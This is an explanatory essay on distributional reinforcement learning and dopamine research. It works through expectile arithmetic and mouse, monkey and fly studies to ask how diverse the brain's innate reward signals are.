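Suppose a cue predicts a reward of either 1 or 9 units, with equal odds. A learner that keeps only an average will settle on 5 for this cue and for one that always brings 5, so it can't tell them apart. *Distributional reinforcement learning*, which AI researchers developed, lets a learner distinguish the two cues by making many predictions at once.

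Each prediction is trained by its own error, and the pair makes up a channel. For channel *i*, the error is

δ*ᵢ* = *r* + γ*Vⱼ*(*s′*) − *Vᵢ*(*s*)

where *Vⱼ*(*s′*) is a prediction drawn at random from those for the next situation. The channel then adds α*ᵢ*⁺ × δ*ᵢ* to its prediction if the error is positive, and α*ᵢ*⁻ × δ*ᵢ* if it is negative. Ordinary temporal-difference learning uses the same rate for both. Here the two rates can differ, and they differ by different amounts in different channels. The channel's *asymmetry* is α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻), which is 0.5 when good and bad surprises count equally.

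A channel with an asymmetry of 0.9 gives positive errors nine times the weight of negative ones. If it starts with a prediction of 5, a reward of 9 is 4 better than predicted and a reward of 1 is 4 worse. The good surprise counts for more, so on average the prediction rises. As it rises, good surprises get smaller and bad ones get larger, until the weighted surprises cancel out. With *V* for the prediction and τ (tau) for the asymmetry, this happens when

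τ × (9 − *V*) = (1 − τ) × (*V* − 1), which gives *V* = 1 + 8τ

The table shows where three channels settle, and what happens if a reward of 5 then unexpectedly follows the cue for the gamble.

| Asymmetry | Prediction after the cue for 1 or 9 | Prediction after the cue for a certain 5 | Error when 5 follows the cue for 1 or 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5 | +3.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 5 | −3.2 |

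The same reward of 5 is more than the pessimistic channel predicts and less than the optimistic one predicts. After a cue that guarantees a reward of 5, no channel would register an error. With enough channels, the predictions together describe the shape of the whole reward distribution. Even the optimistic channels predict no more than the 9 units that the animal sometimes gets.

Statisticians call these settling points *expectiles*, which generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median. If each channel responded only to the direction of the error, it would settle on a quantile. With an asymmetry of 0.75, it would settle at the point below which three quarters of the rewards fall. Expectiles describe dopamine neurons better than quantiles do because the neurons' firing varies with the size of the error.

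The channels also need to stay fairly separate. Each error has to go back mainly to the prediction that produced it, because if all the errors mix completely, the learner learns only a single average. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which the method worked even with a good deal of mixing. This matters because the brain probably doesn't have perfect one-to-one connections.

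AI researchers adopted the method because it improves performance, by a factor of two or more in some systems. Many of these systems still choose the action with the best average, so the improvement doesn't have to come from better choices between gambles. Dabney and colleagues suggest that the learner also forms a better representation of its surroundings. They trained networks on a task in which a picture of a bird always led to a reward of 1, while a picture of a dog led to −1 or 3 with equal odds. The averages are the same, so a learner that predicts only the average doesn't need to tell birds from dogs. The distributional learner, given the same rewards, did tell them apart, and it adjusted much faster when dogs began to bring 3 every time. Its advantage shrank greatly when aeroplanes and ships replaced the animals at the same time as the rewards changed.

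### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons in mice

Dabney and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, tested the theory on recordings that a Harvard laboratory had already made of mouse neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain that contains many dopamine neurons. The Harvard researchers had altered the mice so that blue light would activate only their dopamine neurons, then identified those neurons by flashing the light and seeing which cells fired.

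In one task, thirsty mice received a drop of water that could be any of seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. Dabney and colleagues estimated the *reversal point* of each of 40 dopamine neurons, the drop size at which its response changed from a dip in firing to a burst. The lowest reversal point fell between the two smallest drop sizes and the highest between the two largest. If every neuron carried the same error, the reversal points would differ only by noise. When a 5-microlitre drop arrived, 13 of the 40 neurons fired significantly above their baseline and 10 fired significantly below it.

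When the researchers split the trials at random into two halves, a neuron's reversal point in one half predicted its reversal point in the other, with a correlation of 0.58, so the differences between neurons were not just noise. Neurons also differed within a single mouse. In the mouse with the most recorded neurons, 6 of 16 responded to the 5-microlitre drop with a burst and 5 with a dip.

The other task kept the amount of water fixed and varied the odds. One odour meant a 10 per cent chance of water, another 50 per cent and a third 90 per cent. On the single-number account, every neuron's response to the 50 per cent odour should fall at the same relative position between its responses to the other two. But of 31 neurons, 10 had a response significantly more like their response to the 90 per cent odour, and 9 had one significantly more like their response to the 10 per cent odour. Chance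 would have produced about 3 such neurons in all.

Most of these neurons were recorded in separate sessions, so changes in a mouse's expectations from day to day might have produced the differences between them. The researchers checked this by counting how often the mice licked the spout in anticipation, and found no relation between a neuron's optimism and the licking in its session. Four neurons recorded at the same time also differed from one another, which is further evidence that the differences didn't come from changes between sessions, though four is a small number for such an important check.

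The theory also makes a more specific prediction, that neurons that respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones should be more optimistic, meaning they have higher reversal points. The neurons tended to fit this prediction. This is stronger evidence than the variety alone, because neurons could vary in many ways without these two properties being correlated.

Finally, the researchers tried to reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the neurons. They treated the reversal points and asymmetries as expectiles and used a computer to search for the set of rewards that best explained them. The reconstruction had several peaks, which roughly matched the drops the mice had received. A simulated learner with only an average didn't produce this result, and the reconstruction no longer matched when the researchers distorted the measured asymmetries. But the procedure assumes that the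 theory is correct and looks for rewards that fit it. It shows that a scientist who knows how to decode the information can recover it from the neurons, but not that the mouse uses it. The reconstruction for the odours is weaker still, because the researchers couldn't measure asymmetry in that task and had to estimate it from the pattern they had found in the other.

Dabney and colleagues also found optimistic and pessimistic cells among nearby neurons that release GABA, a chemical that usually inhibits other cells. These neurons seem to supply the prediction that dopamine neurons subtract from reward. They are in the midbrain, among mostly innate circuits, but the information they carry comes from experience. So a signal recorded in the supervisor's part of the brain may not be the supervisor's own contribution.

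### The same code in the striatum and cortex

If the striatum averaged all these dopamine signals, their variety would make no difference to the learner. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) therefore studied the striatum in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*. They recorded from thirsty mice that had learned what different odours predicted. Another account of the work, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning in the Mammalian Brain*, describes their use of Neuropixels, thin probes that record many neurons at once. The odours let the team separate the average reward from the variance, which measures how widely rewards spread around that average.

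The striatum tracked variance as well as the average. Of its two main types of neuron, which carry different dopamine receptors, D1 neurons mostly represented the better end of the distribution and D2 neurons the worse end. When the researchers destroyed dopamine inputs to the striatum, the representation of variance became disorganised, but that of the average survived.

That last result links the code to dopamine more firmly than recordings alone could. SensorimotorAI's *RL Debates 4* (2025), a summary of a talk by Lowet, describes the work as causal evidence that the brain computes a full probability distribution of value. "Full" may be too strong, because a circuit could represent a distribution's average, spread and two ends without representing every detail. The results are also from mice, and Jan Drugowitsch, one of the senior researchers, said they still need confirmation in humans,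 according to AZoLifeSciences' *Study Reveals How the Brain Gauges Risk and Reward in Decision-Making* (2025).

In monkeys, the evidence comes from the cortex. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (Muller, Butler and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed recordings from two macaques that chose between pictures, each of which signalled a certain chance of reward. Of 213 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region toward the front of the brain that is important for learning and decisions, 41 carried prediction errors. As with the mouse dopamine neurons, some of these were consistently more optimistic than others, and the optimistic ones gave more weight to good surprises. Two sets of pictures signalled the same chances of reward, and a neuron that was optimistic about one set tended to be optimistic about the other, so it wasn't just responding to a particular image.

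Unlike dopamine neurons, many neurons in the cortex fire more after any cue, even a disappointing one, so a rise above baseline doesn't mean good news. Muller and colleagues therefore measured each neuron's reversal point against its own average response. They found no consistent variety among neurons in two other frontal regions, the orbitofrontal and lateral prefrontal cortex, but these regions had so few suitable neurons that this result is hard to interpret.

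Their second set of recordings tested the theory more stringently because the monkeys had to keep learning. By the time of the first recordings, the monkeys chose the better picture 98 per cent of the time and had little left to learn. In the second task, the values of four cues changed every five to nine trials. If the theory is right, an optimistic neuron should raise its prediction quickly after a good surprise and lower it slowly after a bad one, while a pessimistic neuron should do the opposite. A model with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, and separate scaling of the responses, predicted the neurons' activity better than simpler models did. The neurons' individual asymmetries were also consistent across the two halves of the data.

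The cortex belongs to the learning subsystem, so these neurons can't show that the supervisor sends a rich signal. Muller and colleagues consider it possible that the cortex inherits the code from dopamine neurons in the midbrain, but also that it develops one independently. In the second case, at least some of the richness would come from the learner alone.

### When the reward will come

A reward can be uncertain in its timing as well as its size. The basic equation accounts for delay with a single discount factor, γ, which combines size and delay into one value. With a γ of 0.5, a reward of 2 units one step away is worth 1 now, and so is a reward of 8 units three steps away. In a second channel with a γ of 0.9, the same rewards are worth 1.8 and about 5.8, so a learner with both channels can tell a small reward soon from a large reward later.

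Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, built a model on this principle from many small learners, each with its own discount factor. Each learner discounts at a constant rate, but together they discount hyperbolically, so value falls steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones.

Two papers in *Nature* in 2025 reported that dopamine neurons in mice do vary in this way. Masset and colleagues found that individual neurons discount delayed rewards at different rates, and that a neuron's rate in one task was related to its rate in another. Sousa and colleagues found that neurons vary in sensitivity to both delay and size, so their joint response to a cue held information about how much reward was coming and when. An animal could use this information to plan around its needs, for example by choosing food that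 comes sooner when it is very hungry. But both discount factors in the example applied to the same kind of reward, and the channels differed only in how much they discounted delay.

### Other explanations of the variety

The most direct challenge to the distributional account predates it. In 2016, Eshel and colleagues concluded from the same mouse data that dopamine neurons share a common response function. In their account, each neuron's responses are a scaled copy of the average neuron's, so neurons differ in how strongly they respond but all carry the same signal.

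Dabney and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the time window each team analysed. Eshel's team used the first 600 milliseconds after the reward, in which the common function explains 80 per cent of the variance in the responses. Dabney's team left out the first 200 milliseconds, when neurons respond positively to every drop, probably because of the click of the water feeder. In the remaining 400 milliseconds, the common function explains only 40 per cent of the variance.

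Leaving out the click makes sense, because a response to every drop can't reveal where a neuron switches from a dip to a burst. Still, the striatum receives the early dopamine too. Both teams seem to be right about part of the signal. Dopamine neurons have a lot in common, but they also differ in consistent ways that fit the distributional theory. How large these differences look depends on the measure. Letting each neuron have its own asymmetry improved predictions of its firing by only 3.4 per cent, but simulations suggested that a difference of this size could matter a great deal for reconstructing the distribution.

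Dabney and colleagues report that earlier studies had also found variety in dopamine neurons. One early study of how these neurons respond to odds mentioned it in a footnote, and others attributed it to measurement error. The team tested several explanations of that kind. In the most serious one, all neurons share one prediction, but noise and a limit on how fast each neuron can fire can together make their reversal points look reliably different. That model also makes the more optimistic-looking neurons weight good surprises less, but the recordings show the opposite.

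The asymmetry might instead arise after dopamine is released. D1 and D2 neurons might learn at different rates from good and bad surprises, even if every dopamine neuron carried the same number. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* includes a model of this type, in which D1 and D2 neurons hold separate values but learn from one shared error. This mechanism can't explain the asymmetries in dopamine firing itself, but it could operate alongside them. It also shows that a learner could build several different predictions from a simple signal.

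Louie (2022), in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, explains the asymmetries without separate learning rates. His model starts from *divisive normalisation*, a computation that neuroscientists first proposed for vision, in which a neuron's response levels off as its input grows. In a simple version, a reward *R* becomes

*U* = *R*² / (σ² + *R*²)

where σ (sigma) is the reward that produces half the maximum response. The neuron then learns the plain average of *U*. Take the gamble on 1 or 9 again. For a neuron with a σ of 2, the two rewards become 0.20 and 0.95, with an average of about 0.58, which corresponds to a reward of 2.3. For a neuron with a σ of 20, the average corresponds to a reward of 6.1. A reward of 5 would therefore be better than expected for the first neuron and worse than expected for the second, although both treat good and bad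 surprises in the same way.

Louie simulated 40 such units, matching the number of recorded neurons, and reproduced the range of reversal points, their link with asymmetry, and the reconstruction of the distribution. His model is an alternative to separate learning rates, but it supports the claim that dopamine neurons can encode a distribution. Experiments could tell the two mechanisms apart because, in Louie's model, a neuron's asymmetry depends on the size of the rewards relative to its σ. The asymmetry should therefore change when rewards become much larger or smaller, even if the neurons keep their order from most to least optimistic. Louie also cautions that nobody knows whether the brain reads out expectiles the way the researchers did.

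His model allows for a larger innate contribution than the others do. The variety could come from differences in the number or strength of each dopamine neuron's reward inputs, and genes might help set those differences. The supervisor would then send each neuron a differently scaled and curved version of the reward.

### A fuller description of the same reward

Even on that account, every channel receives the same reward. In the error equation for distributional learning, both predictions have a channel label, but the reward, *r*, does not. The channels differ in their predictions and in how much an error changes those predictions.

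The water task puts a rough limit on how much information the supervisor could have given the mouse. Identifying one of the seven possible drops takes at most about 2.8 bits, so the dopamine neurons' responses can't contain more than that about which drop arrived, however many neurons respond. The responses may contain a great deal about what the mouse expected, but the mouse learned that from earlier drops.

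A distributional code can still affect what an animal does. Dabney and colleagues give the example of a rat that will starve unless it gets a certain amount of cheese, and should therefore gamble on a large but unlikely reward. A rat that needs 6 units to survive the night should prefer the gamble on 1 or 9 to a guaranteed 5. Animals do change their attitude to risk when they are hungry, and a rat that already knows the whole distribution could change at once, without new learning. The recordings don't test this, but if hunger signals from the hypothalamus can shift behaviour toward the optimistic predictions, the supervisor has some influence over how boldly the animal pursues a reward, as well as over which rewards it pursues.

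The distributional code can represent that water is likely, that the amount varies, or that it will come late, but it can't give the animal something new to care about. It can't turn a signal about water into one about friendship or the safety of offspring, because those would need innate circuits that detect them and produce their own reward. Someone steering an AI toward honesty would face the same limit. If the reward doesn't distinguish honest answers from convincing ones, learning its full distribution won't add that distinction.

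Distributional coding therefore matters less to the second premise than it first seems to. The signal that trains the striatum carries more information than a single average, but most of the extra information is about the learner's own predictions, and a narrow primary reward could produce all of it. Marblestone's claim that the brain's supervision signals are highly diverse needs other evidence, which these experiments were unlikely to provide because they mostly varied the size, odds and timing of one kind of reward. Dopamine neurons also respond to threats, to the animal's own movements and to different types of reward, and some of that variety may well originate in the supervisor.

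## Measuring the reward signal: how many different things dopamine neurons report

In situations richer than those in the distributional coding experiments, researchers have found dopamine neurons that respond to the animal's speed, to strange objects, to unexpected turns, or more to juice than to banana. Here too, the variety makes the supervisor's signal richer only if it enters through primary reward.

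### Dopamine neurons in a virtual maze

Engelhard, Finkelstein and colleagues (2019), in *Specialized coding of sensory, motor and cognitive variables in VTA dopamine neurons*, trained 20 mice to run through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. White towers appeared briefly on the left and right as a mouse ran down the stem, and the mouse got water if it then turned toward the side where more had appeared. A wrong turn brought a tone and a three-second delay. The mice chose correctly on about 78 per cent of trials.

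The researchers watched the neurons through a lens implanted above the ventral tegmental area, using a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active. They recorded 303 dopamine neurons. Of these, 284 responded to at least one of the variables in the table, and many responded to several.

| What the neuron's activity followed | Neurons, out of 303 |
|---|---|
| Whether the trial ended in reward | 232 |
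| Speed, acceleration or angle of view | 137 |
| Whether the previous trial had brought a reward | 95 |
| Position along the stem | 91 |
| Towers on the left or right | 77 |
| Whether the mouse was about to choose correctly | 69 |

The neurons fell into five groups, each of which responded strongly to a different variable while the mouse was still in the stem. Neurons in the same group tended to lie near one another. But all five groups responded to reward, and most neurons were more active when the mouse received water than when it did not. The review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* similarly contrasts the varied responses of dopamine neurons to behaviour with their rather stereotyped response to errors in predicting reward.

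The 303 neurons provided far fewer than 303 independent signals, because they also rose and fell together in ways that the behavioural variables didn't account for. Those variables accounted for about 26 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activity. When Engelhard and colleagues added the activity of the other neurons they had imaged at the same time, the figure rose to about 51 per cent.

For the argument about weak supervisors, when the neurons differed matters more than how many variables they encoded. They differed most as the mouse ran down the stem, when it had received nothing and *r* was 0. If the neurons were signalling prediction errors, those differences must have come from learned predictions. The neurons were most alike when the water arrived and the innate circuits could contribute to the signal.

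### One reward and many features

Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist on the team, had expected the ordinary prediction-error account to explain these recordings, according to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*. That account couldn't explain such varied responses. In 2024 Daw, Rachel Lee and colleagues published a *feature-specific* model, which keeps the single reward but splits the prediction by feature.

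In the ordinary account, the cortex describes the animal's situation with many features, and the striatum adds them up into one value. Real connections don't converge so completely. A patch of striatum receives some features and not others, and it sends its output to some dopamine neurons and not others. In the new model, dopamine neuron *i* therefore computes an error from its own feature, φ*ᵢ* (phi), and a learned weight, *wᵢ*, for how much reward that feature predicts:

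δ*ᵢ* = *r*/*N* + *wᵢ* × [γφ*ᵢ*(*s′*) − φ*ᵢ*(*s*)]

Here *N* is the number of neurons, so each receives an equal share of the same reward.

Suppose there are only two neurons, the water is worth 10 units, and γ is 1. The "tower neuron" has a feature with a weight of 4 that switches from 0 to 1 when the correct side takes the lead. The "position neuron" has a feature with a weight of 6 that switches from 0 to 1 at the end of the stem. The tower neuron signals an error of 4 when the correct side takes the lead, and the position neuron signals an error of 6 at the end of the stem. Neither neuron signals an error at the other's event.

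Then the trial ends, and both features return to 0. If water comes, the tower neuron signals 5 − 4 = 1 and the position neuron signals 5 − 6 = −1. If it doesn't, they signal −4 and −6. Water therefore raises both signals by exactly 5, even though the neurons seemed specialized in the stem. Their errors also add up to the error of an ordinary learner, which is 0 when the expected water comes and −10 when it doesn't.

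Daw's group went back to the maze recordings to check whether the neurons that responded to towers were simply detecting them. A tower on the right makes the mouse more likely to choose correctly if the right side already has more towers, but makes the choice harder if the left side does. The neurons responded much more strongly to towers on the side that was already ahead, as the model predicts. Joshua Dudman, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, objects in The Transmitter that the model fits the data only qualitatively.

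The model also leaves open where a feature comes from. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* describes a dopamine signal in the dorsomedial (upper, inner) striatum that is specific to visual features. The model would predict this if the signal came from visual parts of the cortex by way of the striatum. But according to the paper, the signal might instead come from the superior colliculus, which belongs to the steering subsystem. In that case, the recording would be evidence of variety in the supervisor.

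### Threats, actions and neutral events

Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, seems to have little to do with reward. Menegas, Akiti and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, found that activity in the dopamine axons there increased with the novelty and intensity of a stimulus but didn't encode reward value. When they destroyed these neurons, mice avoided novel or intense stimuli less, although their initial avoidance was unaffected. This suggests that the dopamine teaches the animal to keep avoiding a stimulus, while other circuits trigger the first retreat.

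This teaching signal can conflict with the pursuit of reward. Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, confronted mice pursuing rewards with a moving object. At first the mice failed to get the rewards, though they gradually improved. Dopamine in the tail promoted avoidance even when this meant the mice missed rewards.

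This is some of the best evidence from mammals for variety that starts in the supervisor. An innate circuit can measure a sound's loudness or an object's approach speed without the cortex. Novelty is a less clear case because detecting it depends on what the animal remembers, and some of that memory may be in the learner.

*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a different signal in the same region. Mice poked their noses into a central port, heard a burst of overlapping tones, and had to choose the left or right port depending on whether the tones were mostly low or high. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse moved toward the side opposite the recording site, but hardly changed when the reward came. Dopamine in the ventral striatum did respond to the outcome.

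They argue that the tail receives an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its situation predicted that action. In a simple version, if a low tone predicts a left turn with a probability of 0.2, a left turn produces an error of 0.8. Once practice raises the probability to 0.95, the error falls to 0.05.

Several results fit this account. The signal shrank as the mice learned, and changes in their speed and turning didn't explain the decline. It was smaller when a mouse had just made the same choice after the same sound. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the same movement produced a larger signal. Unexpectedly large or small rewards made no significant difference to the signal.

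Greenstreet and colleagues also tested whether the signal affects learning. Stimulating dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice chose a port made them more likely to repeat that choice when they heard the same sound. Similar stimulation in the ventral striatum had no significant effect. Mice that had lost the dopamine neurons projecting to the tail of the striatum learned more slowly and reached a lower level of performance.

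The action prediction error reinforces whatever the animal does, so it can't teach a mouse which port is better. In the researchers' simulations, it helped only alongside a reward prediction error, by stabilising choices that reward had already favoured. It gives the animal another dopamine signal, but no further guidance from the innate circuits about what to want.

This finding is hard to reconcile with the threat signal in the same region. Greenstreet and colleagues saw no significant response to sounds in the tail, even when they played unfamiliar white noise to mice exploring an open arena. The sounds may not have been intense or threatening enough, or the tail may receive both signals, from neurons that these measurements couldn't separate.

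Dopamine also tracks errors in predicting events that have no value. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine release while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, before either was linked to reward. Release in two parts of the striatum correlated with errors in predicting the neutral cues, and later with errors in predicting reward. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, reported that the pattern of activity across many dopamine neurons indicates which sensory event the animal had mispredicted.

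Such a signal could help an animal learn how its surroundings work. The next event supplies the correction, much as the next word does when a language model trains on text, so no innate circuit has to evaluate whether the event is good or bad. Researchers who count everything dopamine neurons signal will therefore overestimate how much information the supervisor gives the learner.

### Innate pathways in mice and flies

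Some of the differences between dopamine neurons seem to be innate. In *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) recorded 52 of these neurons in mice that had learned that a reward came two seconds after a tone. They labelled each cell so that they could find it afterwards and test it for three proteins. Sixteen neurons encoded the reward, 17 licking, 9 the tone and 8 other movements. Thirteen encoded more than one of these, and 20 encoded none.

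A neuron's position in the midbrain didn't clearly predict what it encoded, whereas Engelhard and colleagues found spatial groups. Position and proteins together were a better predictor, because they indicate which part of the striatum a neuron probably connects to. Neurons that probably project to the lateral striatum fired more when the expected reward came, but the ten that probably project to the dorsomedial striatum didn't. Recordings from dopamine axons in four other mice showed much the same regional differences.

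The proteins a cell makes depend on which of its genes are active, so these results suggest that development sets up different dopamine pathways to different parts of the learner. But every mouse in the experiment got the same kind of reward, so the pathways might differ only in how they process that reward and the predictions about it. The results are therefore evidence that the brain has innately different ways of delivering dopamine signals, but not yet that it has different innate rewards.

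The fruit fly is a clearer case. It uses its mushroom body, which Chen and Macosko compared to the mammalian learning subsystem, to learn which odours to approach or avoid. Cells that carry odour information run through a series of compartments. Roughly 20 types of dopamine neuron serve these compartments, with distinct types for each one. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* (Jiang and Litwin-Kumar, 2021) describes part of this arrangement. If an odour cell and a compartment's dopamine neurons are active at about the same time, the connection between the odour cell and that compartment's output neuron changes. The output neurons then bias the fly toward particular actions.

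Different dopamine neurons in insects respond to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant stimuli. A fly can therefore learn about water and danger through separate signals, without combining them into a common reward. We would expect this pattern if the supervisor itself produced many parallel teaching signals.

The fly's dopamine neurons also respond to novelty, movement and learned expectations. Jiang and Litwin-Kumar built a model to study how learning could work with such mixed signals. It had 200 odour cells, 20 output neurons, 20 dopamine neurons and 60 neurons that fed information back to them. They first optimised the wiring over many learning tasks, as a stand-in for evolution and development. They then froze the wiring and let the model learn new odours only through dopamine.

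The model learned new associations and weakened them when the reward stopped. It also learned to value an odour that came before another odour that predicted reward. Models without the feedback connections failed at these harder tasks. Individual dopamine neurons in the successful models responded to different mixtures of things, and the reward prediction error appeared only in the activity of the whole population. So an innate circuit with separate compartments may still depend on information from the learner to teach well.

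Byrnes thinks mammals have something comparable on a larger scale. In *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies*, he proposes that brain areas such as the ventral striatum contain dozens to hundreds of copies of one learning circuit, each with its own dopamine signal from the brainstem. One copy might learn when to salivate, for example. If the mouth suddenly fills with salt, the brainstem can then send a signal that corrects that circuit for not triggering salivation earlier. But this is a theory, and nobody has counted such circuits in a mammal.

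Separate dopamine signals might also blur together, because dopamine axons in mammals branch widely and dopamine spreads beyond the point of release. The simulations in *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* suggest that broad, unspecific connections could, in principle, still carry several usable error signals at once. They don't show that the striatum works this way.

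### Separate values for food and water

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, set out what an animal could do with separate reward signals. Their model keeps a value for each type of reward and combines the values according to what the animal currently needs. For reward type *i*, the error is

δ*ᵢ* = *rᵢ* + γ*Vᵢ*(*s′*) − *Vᵢ*(*s*)

The reward now has a label, which it didn't have in the distributional or feature-specific equations. The total value of a situation is

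*V* = *m*₁*V*₁ + *m*₂*V*₂ + …

where each weight *m* stands for a need such as hunger or thirst.

Suppose a rat has learned that the left lever brings 8 units of food and 1 of water, and the right lever 2 of food and 6 of water. Only the weights change between the rows of this table.

| Weight on food | Weight on water | Value of left lever | Value of right lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 3.2 |
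| 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 6.4 |

The hungry rat prefers the left lever, but as soon as it becomes thirsty, it prefers the right, without having to press either lever again. An ordinary learner that trained while hungry would have stored only the totals, 8.2 for the left lever and 3.2 for the right. After becoming thirsty, it would keep pressing the left lever and lower that lever's stored value a little each time. If it corrected a tenth of the error with each press, it would need 22 presses before the right lever had the higher value.

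Real rats can make this switch at once. In an experiment that Millidge and colleagues describe, rats learned to associate one lever with sweet juice and another with extremely unpleasant salt water. The experimenters then put the rats into a state that imitated severe salt deprivation, which they had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever.

Reward Bases isn't the only explanation, because the rats might have used a learned model of the world to work out what each lever would bring and whether it would meet their new need. Millidge and colleagues argue that such planning is complex and probably needs the cortex, whereas even fruit flies adjust their behaviour to hunger. That makes a simpler mechanism plausible, but it doesn't show that the salt-deprived rats used one.

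If the model is right, the hypothalamus has more control over behaviour than a stream of rewards would give it, because it could change the weights and so the value of thousands of things the animal has already learned about. Courting songbirds may be an example. The Transmitter reports that when researchers offered water to male birds while a potential mate was responding to their song, the birds' dopamine neurons stopped responding to the water and to the song, and responded to the female's call instead.

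Needs also seem to affect the learning itself. Millidge and colleagues cite an experiment in which animals learned about a food cue while either hungry or sated. Dopamine neurons later responded to the cue, as usual, in the animals trained hungry, but only to the food in those trained sated, as if these animals had learned nothing. The model can reproduce this by multiplying each error by the current need, so that a well-fed animal learns little about food.

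Millidge and colleagues looked for separate reward signals in real neurons by reanalysing recordings that Armin Lak and colleagues had made from a monkey. Five pictures signalled how much juice or banana the monkey would get. In 7 of 19 dopamine neurons, the response to value depended on the type of reward. The researchers shuffled the juice and banana labels 1,000 times and never found as many such neurons.

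One neuron fired less than usual after the picture for the largest piece of banana, even though that was the monkey's second-favourite reward. Another neuron, recorded the same day, followed the monkey's preferences regardless of reward type, so a change of appetite between days can't explain the difference. Most neurons responded to a mixture of the two rewards. Simulations suggested that the striatum could still learn separate values from such mixtures. But the data came from only 19 neurons in one monkey, and Millidge and colleagues call the test preliminary.

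### Telling the two explanations apart

The variety in dopamine signals comes from the learner in the feature-specific model and from the supervisor in Reward Bases. The maze experiment can't show which model is right. Every mouse in it worked for water, so the recordings would not have revealed a separate signal for food.

The monkey recordings don't settle the matter either, because the neurons were responding to pictures before any juice or banana had arrived. The monkey's cortex may have a learned feature for "banana is coming", and a dopamine neuron that received this feature would respond more strongly to banana even if innate circuits sent every neuron the same reward signal. Millidge and colleagues found that value and reward type described the responses more simply than a separate response to each picture did. The neurons are therefore unlikely to have been responding merely to particular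 images, but a learned feature for bananas would produce the same result.

A better test would be to give a hungry and thirsty animal unexpected food and water, in amounts it likes equally, and record the same neurons' responses to each. If all the neurons receive one common reward signal, a neuron that responds twice as strongly as its neighbour to food should also respond about twice as strongly to water. If they receive separate signals for food and water, that ratio would vary from neuron to neuron, and making the animal hungrier should strengthen the response to food mainly in the neurons that respond more to food.

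Tastes and smells complicate this test, because an animal has usually learned what they predict. Researchers could use flavours new to the animal, or temporarily silence the inputs that carry predictions from the striatum. Any remaining differences would be more likely to come from innate circuits. Millidge and colleagues mention a recent study in which some dopamine neurons responded more to food and others more to water. That result is closer to the evidence needed than the monkey's responses to pictures.

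The two models are also compatible. An error equation could have one label on the reward and another on the prediction, and different parts of the midbrain could rely on each to different degrees. The evidence on threats and the results from flies make a single innate reward unlikely, so Marblestone is probably right that the supervisor sends several kinds of signal. The number of kinds in mammals is unknown, and it could be far smaller than the variety of dopamine responses suggests.

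### A challenge to the prediction-error account

All of this assumes that dopamine signals some kind of prediction error. Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues challenged that assumption in 2022 with a model called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). In their account, dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to look back and work out what caused it.

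How often a reward follows a cue can differ from how often the cue precedes the reward. Suppose a tone sounds ten times, juice follows five of them, and juice never comes without the tone. An animal that hears the tone can expect juice half the time, but looking back from the juice, it finds that the tone came first every time. ANCCR learns from the backward relation and uses it to calculate the forward one.

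Jeong and colleagues compared the models in 11 experiments, and The Transmitter reports that ANCCR predicted dopamine release better than the classic model in each. In one, mice repeatedly received sugar that they couldn't predict. The classic model predicts that the dopamine response will shrink with repetition, but the response grew, as ANCCR predicts. Namboodiri also objects that the classic model requires an animal to track the time since every cue that might turn out to matter, which he considers impossible. And he worries that researchers can adjust the model's inputs until it fits almost any data.

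Joe Paton, who directs the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme, replied that his group had run the same tests and could explain most of the results with other versions of the prediction-error model, though it hadn't yet published that work when The Transmitter interviewed him. He thought the experiments may have refuted one version of the model but not the whole family. Namboodiri accepted the point but answered that animals can't be using a different algorithm for each paper. This seems fair, because a family of models explains less than it appears to if its assumptions have to change from one experiment to the next.

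Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, tested mice in a task that weakens the link between a cue and its reward. They concluded that the forward relation, from cue to outcome, explains both the animals' behaviour and dopamine in the ventral striatum. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, concede that the original theory is probably too simple but defend a broader version, meant to explain dopamine's gradual rise as an animal nears a reward, its responses to sights and movements, and its influence on the animal's choice of action.

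Dudman and Luke Coddington, a colleague at Janelia, doubt the standard account for a different reason. They still see sizeable dopamine responses to rewards that an animal has learned to expect, and they propose that dopamine sets how quickly the animal learns. If either their proposal or Namboodiri's is right, researchers can't recover the supervisor's contribution from a recording by adding the prediction back to the error. But something must mark sugar as important to an animal that has never tasted it, and innate circuits are the obvious candidate. So the dispute makes primary reward harder to measure but gives little reason to doubt that it exists.

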